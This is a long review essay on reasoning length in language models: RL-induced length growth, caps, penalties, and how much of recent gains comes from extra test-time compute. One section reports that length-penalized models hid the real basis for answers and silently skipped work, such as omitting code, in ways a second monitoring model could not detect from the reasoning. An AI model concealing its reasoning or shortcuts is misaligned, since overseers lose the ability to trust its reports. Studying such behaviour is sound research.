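More tokens cannot improve the score on a problem that a model solves every time. In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) identified questions for which every sampled response was correct at the start of GRPO training, then tracked them as training went on. The responses to these questions became longer, even though such questions give the algorithm no reward signal.

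The same growth occurred on test questions, which the model never trained on, so it must have come from updates on other problems. Wu and colleagues also found that words such as "wait" and "however", which often begin a new stretch of reasoning, became more frequent on both easy and hard problems. They conclude that the model learns from hard problems to doubt and check its reasoning, then does so even on problems where it has no use. This fits the earlier point that a network shares its parameters across problems.

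Responses also grew longer when the researchers trained the same starting model by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. The tendency to write more on easy problems therefore does not require reinforcement learning or a flaw in a particular reward or loss.

Responses to hard problems grew more than responses to easy ones. This could mean that the model learned to use more tokens where they help, as supporters of the search view may argue, but it would also happen if training lengthened all responses by the same factor. If every response doubles, a 2,000-token response to an easy problem gains 2,000 tokens, while an 8,000-token response to a hard one gains 8,000. A larger percentage increase on hard problems would be better evidence of adaptation.

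Tang and colleagues reported a similar pattern, length inertia, but the set of questions they followed changed as the model improved. Wu and colleagues fixed their set at the start, so harder questions could not enter later and raise the average. Their result makes it more likely that length inertia is real and not just an effect of the changing questions.

The two groups explain the growth differently. Tang and colleagues attribute it to their training loss, which doesn't divide by the length of each response. But Wu and colleagues saw growth with GRPO, which does divide by length. So the loss may speed up or slow down length inertia, but it can't be the only cause.

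Tang and colleagues also note that when they doubled the cap, responses became longer on all problems, not just difficult ones. They conclude that the model uses whatever length it is allowed. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that R1 adapts its computation to each problem, unless a model can write more on hard problems than on easy ones while writing too much on both.

Growth in response length on solved problems clearly favours the view that training adds useless length. It is weaker evidence against learned search than it may seem, because a reward for correct answers alone doesn't penalize length. Under such a reward, rechecking can be useful whenever an answer might be wrong, and even on an easy problem the result of the check isn't certain in advance. The growth is also expected under the amplification view if training makes an existing habit of checking more common on all problems.

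### Why the same lengths fit opposite explanations

Even perfect data on length and correctness could not settle the dispute. Suppose two models each solve a problem 57% of the time, under a length cap that allows eight attempts. For both models, correct responses average about four attempts and wrong responses use all eight.

The first is the retrying model with a perfect check described earlier, which fails only when it reaches the length cap. The second model starts 43% of its responses with a mistaken approach and repeats it until the cap. In the rest, it reaches the correct answer, with the same spread of lengths as the first model.

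In both cases, wrong responses are twice as long as correct ones, and longer responses to the same problem are less often correct. Doubling the cap would raise the first model's accuracy to 81.5% but leave the second's at 57%. A researcher who saw only the lengths and scores would miss this difference and call both models wasteful.

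## What happens when response length is changed on purpose

Researchers can tell such models apart by setting response length deliberately, and they have run many experiments that do this. Changing the length cap or the reward during training also changes what the model learns. Making a trained model stop early or continue leaves its weights unchanged, but the model may then write text it would never have written by itself.

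### Raising the cap

When DeepSeek doubled the cap on R1-Zero's response length, the model's accuracy and response length both jumped, and *DeepSeek-R1* attributes both jumps to the new cap. When Tang and colleagues doubled the smaller Ring model's cap from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, responses nearly doubled in length but the reward hardly rose.

R1-Zero's gain came in a sudden jump, which left little time for learning, so much of it may have come from responses that could now finish. If a length cap cuts off 10% of responses, and 40% of those would reach a correct answer with more room, raising the cap immediately adds four percentage points of accuracy, provided the test also allows the longer responses. If only 5% of them would reach a correct answer, accuracy rises by half a point, though the responses may lengthen just as much.

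The two results are therefore compatible if R1-Zero was often close to a solution when it ran out of tokens and the Ring model was not. This is plausible because R1-Zero was much larger and had already trained for 8,200 steps. DeepSeek also measured accuracy on AIME, while Tang and colleagues measured reward on their training problems. Tang and colleagues estimate that 67.6% of real-world mathematics problems take fewer than 4,000 tokens to solve, and a cap above 16,000 can't help with those. We would need to know how many responses reached each cap, and how many of those finished correctly when allowed more tokens, to settle the question.

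DeepSeek's evidence comes from one run. There was no parallel run that kept the old cap, although the timing makes another cause unlikely. The Ring experiment has a proper comparison, but for only one model.

### Shortening responses with a low cap

A low cap on response length works as a length penalty. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) found that reinforcement learning with a cap of about 4,000 tokens shortened responses without any other penalty and generally maintained accuracy. Adding an explicit penalty shortened them further.

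In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained models that already wrote long chains of thought, giving no reward to any response over 4,000 tokens (6,000 for the largest model). They then tested the models with a limit of 32,000 tokens.

| Starting model | AIME 2024 accuracy | Tokens on AIME 2024 | Average tokens on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 29.8% to 34.4% | 16,916 to 3,551 | 10,499 to 2,466 |
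| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.4% to 55.6% | 13,241 to 3,230 | 7,747 to 2,405 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 66.4% to 63.5% | 9,899 to 3,867 | 5,996 to 2,735 |

Earlier attempts of this kind had often lost accuracy. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to the optimization rather than the penalty. At the start of training, all 16 responses to nearly half of the problems received no reward, mostly because they were too long, so the model learned nothing from those problems. With plain GRPO, responses got shorter but accuracy kept falling. The researchers then normalized advantages over the whole batch instead of within each group, loosened the clipping of improbable tokens such as "Wait", and replaced problems on which every response received the same reward. With all three changes, response length fell quickly and then grew again toward the cap while accuracy recovered, apparently because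 the model learned to make use of the tokens still available.

Most of the reduction in length came from wrong responses. On AIME, the 7B model's wrong responses shrank from an average of 736 short passages to 131, and its correct ones from 245 to 108. The 8B model may have lost accuracy because of its training data, since the public training problems were probably too easy for it. The researchers recovered the loss by taking only the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaling them down by 30%, and adding them to the original model. This version scored 66.7% with 5,013 tokens.

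These results don't show that the removed tokens were useless, because the shortened models also had several hundred more steps of reinforcement learning than the models they started from. If that training raised accuracy by eight points and removing tokens lowered it by seven, accuracy would still rise by one point. A fairer comparison is with a model that had the same training without the pressure to be brief.

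### Penalties from the start of training

Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization*, made this comparison. They repeated several published training runs with and without a length term in the reward. One version used the term that Moonshot had designed for Kimi k1.5, but applied it from the first step. For a response of length $\ell$ in a group whose lengths run from $\ell_{\min}$ to $\ell_{\max}$, the term is

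$$\lambda=0.5-\frac{\ell-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}$$

if the answer is correct, and the smaller of λ and 0 if it is wrong. When every response in a group is wrong, the longest gets −0.5 and the shortest gets 0, so the model learns only to write less. Early in training, when a model fails most problems, this pressure can dominate.

Their own version applies the term only to correct responses and ignores small differences in length. It also switches the term off whenever accuracy falls too far below its best level so far.

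| Training set-up | No length term | Kimi's term from the start | Conditional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 79% at 2,632 tokens | 9% at 33 | 93% at 535 |
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 47.2% at 3,072 | 0% at 9 | 48.0% at 1,700 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (mathematics) | 43.0% at 840 | 0% at 8 | 42.9% at 670 |

The collapse explains why Moonshot added its penalty only partway through training. The last column is good evidence that much of the growth in length in the ordinary runs was unnecessary, because models with the same training learned as much or more while writing less. But even the longest of these responses are short compared with R1-Zero's, so the result may not hold for problems that take tens of thousands of tokens.

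Other penalties have reduced accuracy. In *HAPO*, Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2026) recorded the shortest correct response to each training problem and rewarded the model for giving a shorter one. Responses from three 1.5-billion-parameter models became 33–59% shorter, and accuracy dropped by 2–5%.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, shortened the responses of seven Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, without lowering average accuracy on AIME 2025. The 8B model's response length fell from 17,900 tokens to 12,800, while its accuracy went from 65.8% to 67.1%. With 30 problems and eight responses to each, the difference in accuracy is about three responses, so it is safer to say that accuracy held steady than that it improved. For three of the seven models, pass@8, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts, fell, in one case from 83.3%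 to 76.7%. Shortening may therefore have made those models' attempts less varied, which average accuracy doesn't measure.

How training treats wrong responses can decide whether a length penalty works. When Wu, Xu and colleagues left all wrong responses out of the updates, training only distinguished short correct responses from long correct ones. The model learned to favor short responses and stopped reasoning. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) used a method that trains only on the shortest 8 of 16 responses, but responses still grew longer. They suspect this happened because long wrong responses were no longer penalized.

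### A best length in between

Nohara and colleagues used this method only in a side experiment. In their main experiments, they trained many copies of three models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. For each model and task, the copies had the same data, length cap and number of training steps, but training controlled response length by different methods and with different strengths.

Accuracy usually rose with average length up to a point, then leveled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best copy of Qwen3-4B-Base with a penalty scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens, while the copy without one scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. Programming benchmarks showed a similar peak. Doubling the test limit for the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens did not remove the decline, so cut-off responses don't explain it.

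There were exceptions. On AIME 2025, the hardest mathematics benchmark, two of the three models kept improving over the whole range of lengths, and Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 13.3% to 21.5%. The best length probably depends on how hard the problems are. For Qwen3-1.7B, the copy without a penalty matched or slightly outperformed the best penalized copies.

To explain the peak, Nohara and colleagues separate the center of a model's answers from their spread. The center is the most common answer to a problem, and "mode accuracy" is the share of problems on which that answer is correct. The spread, or "mode leakage", is the average share of responses that give any other answer. Suppose two models each answer two problems ten times:

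| | Model with shorter responses | Model with longer responses |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 9 correct, 1 wrong | 6 correct, 4 different wrong answers |
| Problem B | 3 correct, 6 with the same wrong answer, 1 other | 5 correct, 5 different wrong answers |
| Accuracy of single responses | 60% | 55% |
| Mode accuracy | 50% | 100% |
| Mode leakage | 25% | 45% |

The second model's single responses are less accurate, but its most common answer is right on both problems. Similarly, in the trained models, mode accuracy generally kept rising as responses got longer, even where the accuracy of single responses leveled off or fell. Spread was often high at short lengths too, where the models had not yet settled on an answer.

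This matters for majority voting, because mode accuracy is the accuracy of a vote. A length that is too long for a single attempt may still be the better choice for a vote, although each vote then uses more tokens. The models that wrote longer responses had learned something useful, even though any one response was less reliable, so the extra tokens may not simply be wasted.

Each point on these curves is a separately trained model, so a penalty may have improved or harmed what a model learned as well as changing its response length. To rule this out, an experimenter has to vary length without changing the weights.

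### Asking one model for different lengths

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model to write responses of a requested length. They took DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which had already learned long chains of thought, and added an instruction to each problem to think for a certain number of tokens, between 100 and 4,000. The reward was

$$R=\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]-0.0003\,\lvert n_{\text{target}}-n\rvert,$$

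where n is the length of the response. A correct answer that misses its target by 1,000 tokens earns 0.7. If it misses by more than about 3,300, it earns less than a wrong answer of exactly the right length.

After 700 steps, the average length was within about 3% of the target on mathematics problems. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of length, as in Mistral's experiment with shifted weights. Here, however, the same weights produced both the short and the long responses, so differences in what the model had learned can't explain the gain. This is some of the clearest evidence that length itself can raise accuracy, at least up to about 4,000 tokens. The gain was less regular on MMLU, where many questions depend more on knowledge than on reasoning.

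After adjusting for length, words associated with self-correction and verification were about twice as frequent in responses of 4,096 tokens as in those of 512. This fits the search view, although word counts alone can't establish that the checking was what helped.

Learning to control length lowered the model's average score by only about one percentage point, compared with a version trained with the same 4,000-token window but no length targets. A second length-controlled version, trained to treat the target as a maximum, matched the version without targets, often with half as many tokens as the first length-controlled version. It also averaged 46.2% on four mathematics benchmarks with 720 tokens, compared with 41.0% for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with 752. Training had therefore improved the model even at similar length, but this training included imitation of R1 as well as reinforcement learning.

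*HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes applying the same rewards over a much longer range, with targets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. In Ring-Zero's third stage of training, Tang and colleagues sorted the training questions into three levels of difficulty, each with its own instruction and length cap. The finished model can answer any question at any of the three settings.

| Setting | Average tokens | AIME 2026 | HMMT, February 2025 | HMMT, February 2026 |
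|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 68.8% | 61.3% | 52.5% |
| Medium | 8,085 | 90.8% | 80.4% | 74.1% |
| High | 20,817 | 91.4% | 86.3% | 78.4% |

On AIME, moving from low to medium adds 22 points, or about 12 for each doubling of length. Moving from medium to high adds 0.6 points, less than half a point per doubling. These gains don't fit a law in which every doubling adds the same amount. One reason is that at 90% accuracy, few AIME problems are left to solve. On the two sets of problems from HMMT, another mathematics competition, moving from medium to high still adds four to six points.

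The settings differ in more than length. The low setting has a cap of 4,000 tokens, so some of its errors are probably responses that were cut off, and its training questions were easier. The high setting uses a technique to extend the model's context window. Tang and colleagues found that training on all three settings together slightly lowered the model's best scores, which they attribute partly to interference from the shorter settings. The benefit of the longest responses may therefore be somewhat larger than the table shows.

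### Forcing a finished model to stop or continue

Muennighoff and colleagues introduced a more direct method, budget forcing, in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025). If a chain of thought reaches a set limit, a program cuts it off and makes the model answer. If the model is about to finish early, the program inserts "Wait" to make it continue. Neither step requires further training.

Aggarwal and Welleck applied budget forcing to the model they had trained L1 from. Accuracy rose with length but started low, and with 512 or 1,024 tokens it was 20 to 25 percentage points below L1's. Budget forcing often cut the model off in the middle of a calculation, while L1 had learned to fit its reasoning within the limit. A drop in accuracy after a forced stop therefore shows that the model had not finished, but it doesn't show that the problem requires a longer response. Likewise, if inserting "Wait"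 doesn't help, extra tokens may still help when the model continues without being forced to.

In *Does Thinking More Always Help?* (2025), Ghosal and colleagues argue that forcing a model to continue can lower accuracy by making its answers more varied. Nohara and colleagues summarize their model, which treats answers as points on a line. The model's answers follow a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, and the reward is a bell curve with variance $\sigma_r^2$ around the correct answer. If the center of the answers misses the correct one by a distance d, the expected reward is proportional to

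$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\sigma_r^2}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2(\sigma^2+\sigma_r^2)}\right).$$

This is highest when $\sigma^2+\sigma_r^2=d^2$. With d = 3 and $\sigma_r=1$, more variety helps until $\sigma^2$ reaches 8 and hurts after that. If the center is correct, any more variety hurts. Accuracy can therefore rise at first as a model writes more, even if its reasoning isn't improving, because more varied answers sometimes include the right one.

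Real answers to mathematics problems don't lie on a line, so the model is better as an illustration than as a prediction. It also holds the center fixed, whereas in Nohara and colleagues' experiments the center usually moved toward the correct answer as length increased. This suggests that longer reasoning did more than add variety. But they compared separately trained models, while Ghosal and colleagues extended the reasoning of already trained models, so both accounts may be right.

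### Tasks on which longer reasoning hurts

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which more reasoning makes models less accurate. In one task, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are, to which the answer is always two.

In the "controlled" set-up, the researchers requested different amounts of reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to about 85–90% as it reasoned for longer. The simple answer often appeared in its reasoning, which then returned to the irrelevant numbers. When the irrelevant material was code instead of numbers, Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80%, whereas OpenAI's o3 became more accurate with more reasoning.

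In the natural set-up, the researchers requested no particular length, sampled five responses to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer. With five distractions in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as responses got longer. This is the most dramatic figure in the study, but it is not the best evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy, because a model may write more when it is already confused. R1 showed no such decline when the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves.

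In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. With more reasoning, some models gave more weight to plausible but irrelevant facts. Including a few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this. Longer reasoning also lowered accuracy on logic puzzles with many clues, so the problem isn't limited to trick questions.

Gema and colleagues built these tasks to find failures, and they found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. Their results show that more reasoning doesn't always help, but provide little evidence about how often it hurts in ordinary use. The results are also compatible with learned search, since a model that searches for a complicated solution will do badly if the simple answer was right and its checks fail to confirm it.

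### What length penalties do to disclosure

A model trained to keep its responses short might leave the real reason for its answer out of its chain of thought. Researchers tested this by training Qwen3-4B and an eight-billion-parameter Nemotron model on mathematics with a penalty on long correct responses. They then gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored one of the options. Among responses in which the hint changed the answer, they counted how often the chain of thought gave the hint as a reason.

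The models disclosed the hint more often after training with a stronger penalty, and the researchers found no convincing explanation for the increase. If the penalty only shifted responses toward lengths at which the model discloses the hint more often, about 59% of the increase for Qwen3-4B with the strongest penalty would remain unexplained.

Arora and Zanette had reported the opposite in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025). They counted any mention of words such as "Stanford" or "professor" as disclosure, even if the model then said it would ignore the professor's view. Under the stricter definition, disclosure in their models rose with the penalty. The position of the hint in the prompt also changed disclosure rates considerably, so the result depends a good deal on how one measures disclosure.

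Penalizing length had other side effects. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 94% before training to 84% after training with a length penalty when it was asked to count the spelling mistakes in a 2,500-token text that contained only one. In half of its errors, it had skimmed whole paragraphs instead of checking each word. Such shortcuts were not always visible in the chain of thought. In a programming task, a model trained with a strong penalty sometimes left out code it was supposed to copy, and a second language model could not detect this decision from the first model's reasoning.

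These experiments used small models trained only on mathematics and relied on a language model to judge disclosure. The strongest penalty reduced responses to about 15% of their original length. Because an empty chain of thought discloses nothing, the trend must reverse at some shorter length.

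## How much of the gain from reinforcement learning is extra test-time compute?

After reinforcement learning, a model may answer more accurately with the same number of tokens, and it may also improve by writing many more tokens. The length experiments provide evidence of both effects but don't show how much each contributes to the overall improvement. The split matters for cost because a developer pays for training once but pays for tokens every time somebody uses the model.

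### A shift of the curve and a move along it

Suppose we plot a model's accuracy against the number of tokens it uses per problem. If training raises accuracy at a given number of tokens, the curve shifts upward. If the model also writes longer responses, it moves to the right along its new curve. Write $a_0(n)$ and $a_1(n)$ for accuracy with n tokens before and after training, and suppose typical length rises from $n_0$ to $n_1$. Then

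$$a_1(n_1)-a_0(n_0)=\bigl[a_1(n_0)-a_0(n_0)\bigr]+\bigl[a_1(n_1)-a_1(n_0)\bigr].$$

The first bracket is the shift and the second is the move. Here is an invented example:

| | 500 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 36% |
| After training | 38% | 70% |

Accuracy rises by 40 points, from 30% for the old model at 500 tokens to 70% for the trained model at 8,000. The share of this gain that seems to come from extra tokens depends on which change we count first. Training the model at 500 tokens adds 8 points, and then raising the length to 8,000 tokens adds 32, so extra tokens seem to account for 80% of the gain. If we instead give the old model 8,000 tokens first, that adds only 6 points and training adds 34, so extra tokens seem to account for only 15%.

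Both calculations are correct. Training alone gives 8 points, extra tokens alone give 6, and the other 26 require both, because the model learned to use the extra tokens during training. A single percentage therefore means little unless we know which curve it comes from.

### Ord's estimate

Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, measured the move along the new curve in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). He used benchmark data from the research organization Epoch AI on two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5. Sonnet 3.7 is a reasoning model and was tested with different amounts of thinking. Ord assumed that Sonnet 3.5 was its starting model.

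Sonnet 3.7's accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Ord extended this line to the older model's token count and attributed the gap between the line and the older model's score to training. Ord attributed the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens (points) | Gain from more tokens (points) | Share from more tokens |
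|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice competition problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longest chains of thought were about 30 times as long as the older model's responses. That is 4.9 doublings, so each doubling added about 5.7 points on average, and the 6-point shift was about equal to the gain from one doubling of length.

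Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half of the gain to training. They compared the older model to Sonnet 3.7 with its thinking turned off, and acknowledged that Sonnet 3.7 still wrote about twice as many tokens. Ord's method counts that doubling as extra test-time compute.

The correction also has a weakness, because it relies on extending the line to about half the length of Sonnet 3.7's shortest responses. If halving those responses lowered the MATH score by only 2 points instead of 5.7, the shift would be 9.7 points and longer reasoning would account for 71% of the gain. This would not change Ord's conclusion.

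The choice of starting model is a larger uncertainty. If Anthropic had improved the underlying model before the reinforcement learning, part of the shift would come from that improvement, and reinforcement learning would account for even less of the gain at equal tokens, as Ord points out. The older model was also a finished chatbot, already trained beyond predicting text, so the comparison leaves out whatever that training contributed. The comparison also covers only one company's first reasoning model.

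Ord's split corresponds to the 80% in the invented example. Ord counts the whole move along the new curve as test-time compute, although he agrees that training taught the model to use long chains productively. This is reasonable for estimating what the model costs to run, but it doesn't mean that the older model would have improved as much with the same number of tokens.

### Giving the older model more tokens

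DeepSeek tested whether extra tokens help models without this kind of training. On the 2024 competition problems described earlier, a majority vote over 16 GPT-4o responses takes about 11,400 tokens per problem, more than R1's average of 8,793, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports only a minimal improvement. On AIME 2024, a vote over 64 responses raised GPT-4o's score from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% with a single response.

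DeepSeek's explanation is that independent samples can't build on one another, whereas R1 can correct a mistake and continue. Voting also fails when correct answers are rare, while a perfect checker would still pick them out of GPT-4o's responses. The result therefore shows how GPT-4o performs with voting, not the best it could do with the same tokens.

The comparison is weaker still because GPT-4o and R1 have different base models, which differ in pretraining data, size and much else. DeepSeek-V3, a model without long reasoning built on the same base as R1, scored 39.2% on AIME 2024, 30 points above GPT-4o and 41 below R1. Comparing V3 with R1 is fairer, but DeepSeek gives no token counts for V3 on this test, and R1 also learned from examples of reasoning. Those 41 points therefore can't be divided between a shift and a move.

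DeepSeek's results also include voting by Ord's starting model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Voting over 64 responses raised its score on AIME 2024 from 16.0% to 26.7%, or 1.8 points for each doubling of tokens. Sonnet 3.7 gained 45 points from longer reasoning on OTIS Mock AIME, with far less than 64 times the tokens if the ratio was similar to that on MATH. The comparison is rough because the problems differ, but the older model's accuracy under voting seems to rise much more slowly with tokens. A large part of the gain that Ord attributes to longer reasoning therefore probably required both training and extra tokens, like the 26 points in the invented example.

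A cleaner test would compare the same model before and after training with equal numbers of tokens. Some of the experiments described earlier come close:

- Yin and colleagues' gain of about eight points on MATH500 came with little change in typical response length, so it is almost entirely a shift.
- Ye and colleagues' trained 32-billion-parameter model solved only one more AIME problem than a majority vote by the original model, and with 30 problems that difference means little.
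- In Mirtaheri and colleagues' graph experiments, training improved accuracy at every fixed limit on length, but the models were tiny and the task was artificial.

So training can improve a model's performance at a given response length, and this may be most of the gain on problems that need only short solutions. None of these tests covers the range that matters most for current models, where responses grow from hundreds of tokens to tens of thousands.

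### How much training replaces longer thinking

Ord's first essay compares a model from before reinforcement learning with one from after it. The second, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), is about what more reinforcement learning adds once a company already has a reasoning model.

Ord measured the slopes of o1's two curves, both of which cover roughly a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range, more thinking raised AIME accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. More training raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points. Ord treats the second slope as half the first, so training compute has to grow by the square of the factor for thinking:

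$$\text{factor for training}=(\text{factor for thinking})^2.$$

A hundredfold increase in thinking then raises accuracy as much as a 10,000-fold increase in training. The exact figure is sensitive to the slopes. If accuracy rises 16.5 points with each tenfold increase in training, a 60-point gain takes about 4,300 times as much training instead of 10,000. But a later OpenAI chart supports the larger figure, showing accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as training compute grew 10,000-fold between early in o1's training and the end of o3's.

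The same rule predicts that ten times as much training should let a model match its predecessor's score with about a third of the tokens, since the square root of 10 is about 3.2. Ord finds this in OpenAI's comparison of o1 with o3, which had about ten times as much reinforcement learning. He also finds that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same score on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a software benchmark. The GPT-5 comparison is weaker evidence because Ord infers GPT-5's training compute from the pattern.

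These comparisons are evidence that the shift exists and that it takes a lot of compute. On a benchmark where each tenfold increase in tokens adds 30 points, a model that needs a third of the tokens to reach a given score would score about 15 points higher when using the same number of tokens. At least some of this gain may come from other improvements between models. The training slope could also overstate the shift, because OpenAI did not disclose whether thinking time stayed constant as o1 trained.

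At first, even a large proportional increase in reinforcement learning compute added little to total training compute. Ord estimates that the first reasoning models took about 1.01 times as much training compute as their base models. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, as it seems to have done for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord therefore expects most further gains from this kind of training to require more tokens per answer.

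### Two replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that increasing test-time compute often seems more efficient than increasing reinforcement learning, at least on tasks that a model can solve at all. It adds that training also lets the model do some tasks that it couldn't have done before with any amount of test-time compute, though largely by letting it use longer outputs productively.

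The main disagreement is about the future. The 10,000-fold figure depends on a few points read from charts without numbers on the compute axes, and a better training method can change the slope. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which Epoch AI cites, one recipe improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO. Those runs used far less compute than o1 and o3, so they show that the slope can vary but don't establish its value at the largest companies.

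Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises a different objection, that models may use more tokens because they are completing larger tasks. Suppose a model uses 50,000 tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and its successor uses 500,000 on a task that takes ten hours. Tokens per task have risen tenfold, but the cost relative to that of a person's work has not changed. Redwood Research would call this test-time scaling only if the successor needed 500,000 tokens for the one-hour task. It suspects that most progress during 2025 came from completing larger tasks at a similar relative cost, but its charts illustrate the idea with invented data.

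This objection does not affect Ord's figures for MATH or GPQA Diamond, where both models answered the same questions. It matters for long software projects, because a longer program takes more tokens to write, whatever the model's ability. Rising token use on those projects is therefore not, by itself, evidence that models' progress comes from more thinking.

### Length caps and the ceiling of training

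Khatri and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence on how training compute and response length interact. They used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time, mostly on a model with eight billion parameters that had already learned from examples of reasoning. Every 100 steps, they measured its accuracy on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from training. They then fitted this curve:

$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

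$R_C$ is the accuracy after training compute C, $R_0$ is the starting accuracy and A is the ceiling that accuracy approaches. The model has made half of its total gain when C equals $C_{\text{mid}}$, and B sets how steeply accuracy rises.

Raising the cap on response length from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. In an invented example, two runs start at 30%. The short-cap run has an A of 60%, a B of 2 and a $C_{\text{mid}}$ of 2,000 GPU-hours, and the long-cap run has 66%, 1.5 and 4,000. After 4,000 hours, the short-cap run is ahead, at 54% against 48%. After 32,000 hours it is behind, at 60% against 64%. A short experiment could therefore favor the cap with the lower ceiling. This might be why Tang and colleagues saw so little benefit when they doubled the smaller Ring model's cap, if they stopped before the longer responses started to help.

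The higher ceiling alone does not separate the two effects, because the model with the higher cap could also write more when tested. Testing it with a 14,000-token limit would show whether it had also become better at using a short response.

Training methods can change the accuracy ceiling even when the cap on response length stays the same. In a baseline recipe, Khatri and colleagues found that computing the network's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The change made little difference in their final recipe, which was already more stable. With that recipe, accuracy continued to improve over 100,000 GPU-hours of training, and the fitted ceiling was 64.5%. This suggests that training does more than permit longer responses, although average length can still grow under the cap.

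They also compared two ways of keeping responses under the cap. In most runs, a program interrupted overly long reasoning and prompted the model to answer. In another run, they penalized correct responses that approached the limit. Over 16,000 GPU-hours, the two methods led to ceilings that differed by no more than 0.02, the error they estimated from three repeated runs. How developers enforce a cap therefore seems to matter less than how high it is.

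### Do newer models need fewer tokens?

The best direct comparison suggests that newer models can reach a similar score with fewer tokens. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens at high effort to score roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 reached a similar score at low effort with about 5 million, according to Epoch AI. Token use fell by a factor of 8.6, but the cost fell only about threefold because each token cost almost three times as much. If the higher price reflects a larger model, computation fell by less than token use did.

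Better reinforcement learning may explain part of this, but so may better pretraining or training on concise examples. Companies can also train models to be brief. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning much less verbose than Sonnet 3.7's.

Cost data extend further into 2026 but measure money instead of tokens. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. But *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that the price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than the price of a token fell. Both results can be true if levels of performance that models have already reached keep getting cheaper while buyers move to models that use more tokens.

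Models with similar scores can do very different amounts of work. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested current models on 161 questions about scientific images, with three attempts at each. At maximum effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, but Claude made 3.6 times as many calls to tools for running code and inspecting images. Cost per task varied nearly a hundredfold across all the models. Tool calls are only a rough proxy for token counts, since the reasoning before a call can range from a single sentence to a long chain of thought.

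*TuringSpace* (2026) tests models on interactive visual puzzles like those websites use to keep out bots. The stronger models generally thought less. Across ten models at medium effort, the correlation between the logarithm of thinking tokens and success rate was −0.75. This shows that a model's rank depends on more than the number of tokens it uses, but because the correlation compares different models, it doesn't show that thinking lowers a given model's score. Raising the effort setting helped only some of the four models tested at more than one setting. The weaker models thought almost as long about easy puzzles as about hard ones, while the stronger models adjusted their thinking more to the difficulty.

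The software around a model also affects these comparisons. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories tripled its score on puzzle games and made it more efficient. OpenAI changed no weights, so comparing this result with an older model's under the original settings would show an improvement that did not come from training.

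### Why extra reasoning helps less with images

The gain from extra tokens also depends on the kind of question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from leading companies on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. More reasoning improved results far less on these questions than on questions about text and symbols.

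Kelly and colleagues selected questions that had already caused at least one model to fail, and the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt. The result therefore concerns the remaining errors and doesn't mean that reasoning is useless for images in general.

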